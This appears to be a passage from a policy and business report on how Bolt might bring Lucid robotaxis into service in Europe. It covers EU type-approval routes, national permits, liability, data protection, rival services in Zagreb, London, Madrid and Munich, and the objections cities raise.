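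Lucid does not have to wait for the Commission, but none of the alternatives is a good way to bring in thousands of cars.

| Route | Most cars of one type a year | Where the approval is valid |
|---|---|---|
| EU small series | 1,500 in the whole EU | All member states |
| National small series | 250 in each country | The country that grants it, and others that choose to accept it |
| Exemption for new technology | The Commission can set a maximum | One country at first, then the EU if the Commission agrees |
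| Approval of individual cars | No fixed number | Mainly the country that grants it |
| EU unlimited series | No limit | All member states, but not yet open to robotaxis |

Under a national small-series approval, a country can waive some EU requirements if it sets reasonable alternatives. This could suit a first service in one city. But if a country allowed 250 cars a year, Bolt would need 100 years to register 25,000 cars there. If ten countries each allowed 250 a year, it would take ten years, and Lucid might have to satisfy ten authorities with different demands.

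Approving cars one at a time is practical for a handful of unusual vehicles. With 25,000 identical robotaxis, an authority would have to do the same paperwork for each car, repetition that type approval is meant to avoid.

The exemption for new technology, in Article 39 of the 2018 regulation, is more promising. It is meant for designs that lawmakers did not foresee when they wrote the existing rules. Lucid would have to explain which rules its car cannot meet, and show with test results that it is at least as safe as those rules require. A national authority could then give it provisional approval, valid only in that country. Other countries could accept that approval while the Commission decided, with a committee of national representatives, whether to authorise it for the whole EU. If the Commission refused, the provisional approval would end six months later.

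A Tesla driver-assistance system seems to have taken this route. In April 2026 the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road-safety organisation, complained that a committee meeting in private might soon allow hands-off driving across Europe based on one country's approval. ETSC's *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* (2026) concerns a system that still has a human driver, so a similar request for a car without one would probably meet more resistance.

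Lucid would also have trouble explaining why it needed an exemption, because the EU already has rules for driverless cars and Bolt's main obstacle is the number of cars they allow. The Commission could reasonably reply that Lucid should use the small-series scheme. Even if it agreed to an exemption, it could set its own limit on the number of cars.

### Safety questions left for the road

Driving software is harder to type-approve than a seat belt. A laboratory can pull on a seat belt until it breaks, but nobody can list everything the software will meet in a city. *A Laboratory on the Road* (Magnus Eriksson, Lund University, 2026) examines how the 2022 rules deal with this problem. Regulators limit where the car may drive, test how the whole system behaves in chosen scenarios instead of inspecting how it works inside, and rely on road tests and monitoring after launch.

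Eriksson objects that the approval process therefore never settles the main uncertainties about safety. Regulators and manufacturers keep adjusting the rules and the technology after the cars are in service, which in Eriksson's view makes the public subjects in an experiment. This description is fair, because people who choose not to ride in a robotaxi, such as a cyclist in Madrid, still have to share the street with them.

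What regulators should do instead is less clear. If they demanded proof of a very low death rate before allowing any cars on the road, no manufacturer could supply it, because only driving on real roads produces that evidence. Regulators would also have to accept the deaths that human drivers cause in the meantime. The FIA, which represents motoring clubs as well as motor sport, takes a similar view of the UN rules. In its *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), Stefano Ammirati called them the beginning of an evolving framework, not "the definitive validation of this technology".

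The better argument for approving cars in stages is that it limits the harm if the evidence turns out to be wrong. Suppose a system causes one death per million hours of driving, ten times the EU's guide figure, and each car drives 10 hours a day for 350 days a year. A fleet of 1,500 would cause about five deaths in its first year, and a fleet of 25,000 about 88. If the authority approved the smaller fleet first, it could notice the problem and stop the cars before most of the 88 deaths happened.

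A small fleet also produces useful evidence fairly quickly. Bolt would have to drive 600 million km without a death, which would take 30 million hours at 20 km/h. If it added 1,500 cars at the start of each year, it would reach that total in about three years. That is not an unreasonable wait before allowing tens of thousands of cars.

The EU's limit is a crude way to do this, though, because it applies to each type of car and not to each driving system. Bolt could put the same Nvidia software in five types and add 7,500 cars a year, all of which might make the same mistake. The limit also doesn't depend on how the cars perform. After three years with no serious crashes, Lucid could still add only 1,500 more a year, and the manufacturer of a type with a worrying record could add just as many unless an authority stepped in. The Commission could instead let a manufacturer register more cars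 each time it reached a safety target, and fewer if it fell short.

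## National permits, city rules and the robotaxis already running in Europe

Type approval would let Bolt register a Lucid in Madrid, but Bolt would still need permission to carry passengers with nobody at the wheel. Countries grant that permission under their own traffic laws, and cities often have a say too. In Zagreb and London, people can already pay for a ride in a self-driving car, but only with somebody on board who can take over. In early December 2026, Europe had no driverless taxi service open to the general public.

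### What an approved car still needs

The 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, which most European countries have joined, requires every moving vehicle to have a driver. Since July 2022, an automated driving system can meet this requirement, but only if it complies with the country's own rules. Countries therefore have to write rules for these systems before robotaxis can run normally.

The authorities may also have to approve the streets where the robotaxis drive. A city may want to keep a car away from a hospital entrance or a busy tram line, even if the car can handle every street in the district. A company that later adds the motorway to the airport may need a new approval.

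Most countries license passenger transport separately, and many of these rules assume a human driver. In Germany, cars booked through an app usually run as private-hire cars, which must return to base after a trip unless another booking has come in. If a robotaxi made 24 trips a day and had to return to a base 6 km away after one trip in ten, it would drive about 14 km extra each day. In Spain, each private-hire car needs its own authorisation, so 500 robotaxis would probably need 500 authorisations.

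Data protection law applies to robotaxis because their cameras film people who never agreed to it, and some also film their passengers. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, a company that systematically monitors public places on a large scale must first assess the risks to people's privacy. It must also justify how long it keeps the recordings. Bolt might, for example, delete most footage after a day but keep the minute before each emergency stop. Fines can reach 4% of worldwide revenue, which for Bolt in 2025 would have been about €91 million, more than four times its operating profit.

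### How five countries decide

| Country | Main rules | Who decides | Paid driverless rides, December 2026 | Human supervision | Who is liable first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | Road Traffic Act, as amended in 2021 | Federal authority for the car, state authority for the area | Legal with both approvals and a transport licence | Technical supervisor, who can work remotely | The car's keeper |
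| Croatia | National rules and a Zagreb city decision | National authorities and the city | Not yet in Zagreb | Operator aboard on paid rides, nobody aboard in some tests | The car's owner |
| Spain | ES-AV testing framework | Traffic authority (DGT) | Not yet | Safety operator in each WeRide car | The driver, under a law that assumes there is one |
| Luxembourg | Permit for scientific testing | Mobility ministry | No | Operator in each of Bolt's five test cars | Whoever controls the car |
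| United Kingdom | Automated Vehicles Act 2024 and permit regulations of 2026 | Two national agencies and the local taxi authority | Legal with a permit | Permit holder must respond to problems, but nobody has to be aboard | The insurer, if an officially listed car was driving itself |

Germany has had a law for regular driverless operation since 2021, so a company does not have to present its service as an experiment. The Federal Motor Transport Authority approves the vehicle, and a state authority approves the operating area. The law also requires a technical supervisor, who can approve manoeuvres the car proposes, as a remote assistant does, and can switch the car off.

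Germany's 2022 rules, as first adopted, required a technical supervisor to have an engineering degree or a technician's certificate. Bolt might have to pay them well over the €25 an hour assumed in the Madrid cost example. At €40 an hour, with one supervisor for 20 cars, each paid kilometre would cost 10 cents more. That is affordable, but finding enough engineers to work night shifts could be difficult.

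In Britain, the Vehicle Certification Agency judges whether a car can drive itself safely, and the Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency decides whether to permit the service. The local taxi licensing authority, which in London is Transport for London (TfL), must also consent. The UK government's guidance, *Automated passenger service permits* (2026), gives this authority six weeks to answer. If it does not answer, or refuses without written reasons, it legally counts as having consented. If it refuses with written reasons, the company cannot get a permit and has no specific right of appeal.

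TfL therefore has a veto but cannot attach conditions once the six weeks have begun. If it wants fewer cars or different pick-up points, it has to negotiate them before the formal request. The London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) argues that TfL has too little power and should license the services itself, as it does taxis.

Jones Day (2026), a law firm, expects British permits to last 12 to 18 months during the pilot phase, and up to five years once the 2024 law is fully in force, probably in late 2027. Few companies would buy thousands of cars if they could lose the right to run them after a year. The longer permits should be available by the time Lucid can build cars for Bolt.

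Croatia cleared Zagreb's driverless tests under national rules, as Popa reported in *Europe's first truly driverless robotaxi is running in Croatia, on Chinese software* (2026). Zagreb must still amend a city decision before paid rides can run without an operator. Antunović reported in *Tomašević priprema grad za Rimčeve robotaksije, otvara im gotovo sve ulice!* (2026) that the city does not propose to confine the cars to particular roads or districts.

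Spain's permit for WeRide and Uber is a step towards a commercial robotaxi service, but it does not let WeRide carry paying passengers in cars with an empty driver's seat. The companies announced it in September as the country's first "operating licence" for a Level 4 passenger car. According to their statement in Sina Auto's *文远知行获西班牙首张L4级自动驾驶乘用车运营牌照 Robotaxi商业化服务年内上线* (2026), they will first test with a safety operator in every car, to prepare for a commercial service under the same framework.

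### Who pays after a crash

If one of Bolt's Lucids injured a cyclist in Munich, the cyclist could claim directly from the car's liability insurer, because EU law requires cars to have this insurance and allows direct claims. In Germany the car's keeper, the person or company that controls it and bears its costs, is liable even if it did nothing wrong. Bolt would be the keeper of the cars it owned and ran, and normally also of cars it leased for several years. German law caps these no-fault claims at €10 million for deaths and injuries in one accident, twice the limit for an ordinary car, but a victim who proves fault can claim more.

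Bolt's insurer could then try to recover the money from whoever caused the crash, such as Lucid if the brakes had failed or Nvidia if the driving software had missed the cyclist. The revised EU Product Liability Directive should make this easier because it counts software as a product. It covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, which would include all of Bolt's Lucids. The insurer would still have to show that the product was defective, though a court can presume a defect if the company withholds evidence or if the defect is excessively difficult to prove technically.

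Croatia and Luxembourg also hold the car's owner or controller responsible first. Spain's law is less clear, because it makes the driver liable for the risk that driving creates. With nobody in the driver's seat, an insurer could dispute whether anyone it covers is liable. Spain would do better to settle this by law before a robotaxi badly injures a pedestrian.

British law is simpler for the victim. Under a 2018 act, the insurer has to pay for an accident that a car causes while driving itself, and can then recover the money from whoever was responsible. This rule applies only to cars that the government has listed as able to drive themselves safely.

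### What rivals are running

The London Assembly Transport Committee wrote in October that no European city yet had a fully autonomous passenger service. In Zagreb, only invited testers have ridden in cars with nobody at the wheel. The table separates these tests from paid rides.

| City and companies | Cars | Type of operation | Anyone aboard to intervene? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zagreb: Verne, Pony.ai and Uber | 10 in May, 30 planned | Paid rides since 8 April 2026 | Yes |
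| Zagreb: Verne and Pony.ai | Not disclosed | Tests with invited passengers since September 2026 | No |
| London: Uber and Wayve | Up to 15 | Paid rides since 3 September 2026 | Yes, a licensed driver |
| Madrid: WeRide, Uber and AVOMO | 20 in the first phase | Tests, with a public launch planned by the end of 2026 | Yes |
| Munich: Waymo | Not disclosed | Manual driving and mapping, then tests | Yes |

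Uber and Wayve could open in London because they did not need the new driverless permit. TfL licensed their cars as ordinary private-hire vehicles, so a licensed driver has to sit at the wheel and stays legally responsible throughout the trip, as Popa explained in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* (2026). The London Assembly Transport Committee described TfL's approval as a one-year trial. The driverless permit process opened on 15 May, but by 4 September nobody had completed the first stage in London.

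Waymo has also applied to operate in London and wanted to start in 2026, according to Slashdot's *Waymo Is Expanding to Germany* (2026). It is very unlikely to carry the public there without a driver this year. TfL could take until mid-January to answer a formal request received on 5 December. In September, Kersley's *Why driverless taxis aren't coming to London this year* (2026) had already ruled out a 2026 launch, blaming technical problems and infighting at TfL and City Hall.

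For the planned Madrid service, WeRide supplies the technology, Uber finds the passengers and AVOMO runs the cars. Bolt plans a similar division of work with Nvidia and Lucid, but unlike Uber it would not leave the fleet to another company. El Español's *Uber prevé operar vehículos autónomos en Madrid a finales de año* (2026) puts the first phase at 20 vehicles. In late October the partners still planned to open by the end of the year, as Monika reported in *WeRide targets Madrid Robotaxi service launch by end-2026*. If they do, Uber will have a service in Madrid before Bolt's Lucids have collected any data there.

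Waymo is taking longer to launch in Munich, although it had completed more than 20 million trips elsewhere when it announced its plan for the city on 25 August. Waymo's *Servus München* (2026) describes manual driving and detailed mapping, followed by tests with trained specialists at the wheel. Waymo hopes to open to the public towards the end of 2027, about 16 months after the announcement.

### Zagreb, step by step

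Verne, a sister company of the Croatian sports-car maker Rimac, has come closest to a driverless public service. In 2024 it showed a two-seat robotaxi with no steering wheel or pedals and promised to launch in Zagreb in 2026. The service started that year as promised, but it uses the same Arcfox model and Pony.ai software as Bolt's pilot in Luxembourg instead of the two-seater.

| Date | Step | Time since the previous step |
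|---|---|---|
| 26 March 2026 | Verne, Pony.ai and Uber announce their partnership | |
| 8 April | Paid rides begin, with an operator in each car | 13 days |
| 19 August | Uber's customers can book the cars, still with an operator | 19 weeks |
| 10 September | Verne and Pony.ai announce driverless tests | 3 weeks |
| 13 October | Verne sets out a larger driverless phase, starting with employees | 5 weeks |
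| 3 December | Antunović reports the proposed change to Zagreb's rules | 7 weeks |
| 2027 | Verne plans to open driverless rides to the public | At least 4 weeks |

The companies announced their partnership 13 days before the first paid ride, but they must have done most of their preparation before the announcement. The Next Web (2026) reported that the public could book through Verne's app from 8 April. But The Star's *Europe's first commercial robotaxi service rolls out in Croatia* (2026), an AFP report from May, found 10 cars serving a "select number of customers". Both reports can be right, since Verne limited the rides and had a waiting list, according to Total Croatia News' *Zagreb Passengers Shower Praise on Verne Robotaxi Service*.

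The Zagreb service covered 90 square kilometres, including the airport (S&P Global AutoTechInsight's *Pony.ai, Verne and Uber launch commercial robo-taxi service in Zagreb, Croatia*). Uber's customers gained access in August. Browning mistook this launch for a driverless one, but the cars still had a safety operator (Popa, *Uber launches its first European robotaxi rides in Zagreb*, 2026).

The cars began running without an operator in September, but only in tests on a 22-km route from Verne's headquarters through a business district to the airport. Popa wrote that passengers booked these rides through Uber, while EVwire reported that Verne invited the passengers. EVwire's account is more likely, because in October Verne was still planning to begin its next driverless phase with its own employees. That phase should extend the routes to more than 100 km with a fleet of 30 cars, according to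 Oslobođenje's *Verne u Zagrebu pokreće uslugu potpuno autonomne vožnje, bez vozača u vozilu* (2026).

In June Verne hoped to be fully driverless by the end of 2026. It now expects to open driverless rides to the public in 2027, at least nine months after the first paid ride. A delay of a few months is modest for a robotaxi project, and removing the operator in a limited area within five months of the launch was fast. But Pony.ai had been running driverless taxis in China for years, so the Croatian tests mainly had to show that a proven system also worked in Zagreb.

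Verne has not yet shown that the business works. By mid-October it had completed more than 5,000 rides, according to *Verne u Zagrebu pokreće uslugu potpuno autonomne vožnje* (2026). Over 188 days that is about 27 a day, or fewer than three for each of the 10 cars. In the Madrid cost example, a robotaxi needs about 18 trips a day to earn Bolt more than a human driver does. Verne deliberately kept the number of rides low, so these figures are poor evidence about demand and leave the economics untested.

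Public money helped Verne through this period. It received €89.7 million from Croatia's EU-financed recovery plan and has said it is prepared to repay the money if necessary, tportal's *Verne* (2026) reported. That is more cash than all of Bolt's operations produced in 2025.

### What cities object to

City officials worry most about traffic. A former TfL director warned in June that driverless taxis could add to delays and work against the Mayor of London's transport strategy, according to CILT(UK)'s *Former TfL director warns that driverless taxis could increase delays and congestion* (2026). The strategy's target is for 80% of London trips to be made on foot, by bicycle or by public transport by 2041.

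Whether robotaxis add traffic depends on how their passengers travelled before. If a robotaxi drives 40% of its distance empty, a 5-km trip takes 8.3 km of driving. That adds 3.3 km of traffic if the passenger would otherwise have driven a private car, or the full 8.3 km if they would have taken the bus. Replacing an ordinary taxi changes very little, since taxis also drive empty between passengers. Robotaxis would reduce traffic only if passengers shared them or used them to reach trains instead of driving the whole way.

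Operators have a better answer on kerb space, because a robotaxi does not have to park at the passenger's destination. Suppose 500 robotaxis in Madrid make 12,000 trips a day and stop for one minute at each end. They would use 400 hours of kerb time a day, equal to 25 parking spaces occupied for 16 hours. But the stops would not be spread evenly. A car that waits 30 seconds in a bus lane in front of a bus with 40 people on board delays them by a combined 20 minutes. A city should therefore care more about where the cars stop than about how many parking spaces they save, and it can require fixed pick-up points at stations and on busy streets.

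The London Assembly Transport Committee also raised problems that better traffic planning would not solve. The cars on trial in London cannot carry a passenger in a wheelchair, and without a driver nobody can help an older person to the door. The committee also heard of poor interactions between robotaxis and emergency services, and found no convincing plan for helping a passenger who falls ill or is attacked by another passenger. Cameras inside the car would help with the last problem but add to concerns about privacy. Bolt can send human drivers to passengers who need help, as long as enough drivers keep working for it.

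Operators point to their safety record in the United States, but the committee doubted that those results would carry over to London's streets. Jeff Tumlin, who ran San Francisco's transport agency when robotaxis arrived there, also questioned the companies' claims. The doubt about London is reasonable, but only driving there can resolve it, so it supports a cautious trial more than a ban. The technology association techUK (2026) made much the same case for approving the services, drawing on its members' experience of running such vehicles. Zagreb has weighed these risks differently and proposed opening nearly all its streets to robotaxis.

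### Entering many cities with a new car

Bolt could reuse much of its work from one city to the next. In a second German city, the same federal law would apply and Bolt could use the same approved car. It would still need depots, local staff, approval for the new operating area and an agreement with the fire brigade on how to move a stopped car. A new country would add another language and another set of traffic rules. WeRide says it has permits in nine countries, so the paperwork is manageable, though test permits are much easier to get than permission to run thousands of cars.

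Waymo's 16 months in Munich are a useful guide to how long the first city might take. If ADS-ready Lucids reach Bolt in late 2027, the same period would end in spring 2029, about when Lucid could begin volume production. This estimate is optimistic because Waymo's car and software already work without a driver.

If Bolt's city fleets were the same average size as Waymo's, Bolt would have to open about 80 cities. If it prepared ten at a time, with the first ten taking 16 months and each later group eight, it would need six years to open them all, finishing around the end of 2033 if it began in late 2027. Preparing 20 cities at a time would take a little over three years but require twice as many local teams.

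Bolt could instead put 1,000 cars in each of 25 large cities. On the same assumptions, working on ten cities at a time, it could open them all in under three years. But the permits would be harder to get, because each city would have to accept at least 50 times as many cars as Madrid's first phase, which has 20, or London's trial, which has at most 15. Few city governments will agree to that before they have watched a smaller fleet for a year or two, especially if their bus operators and taxi drivers oppose it.
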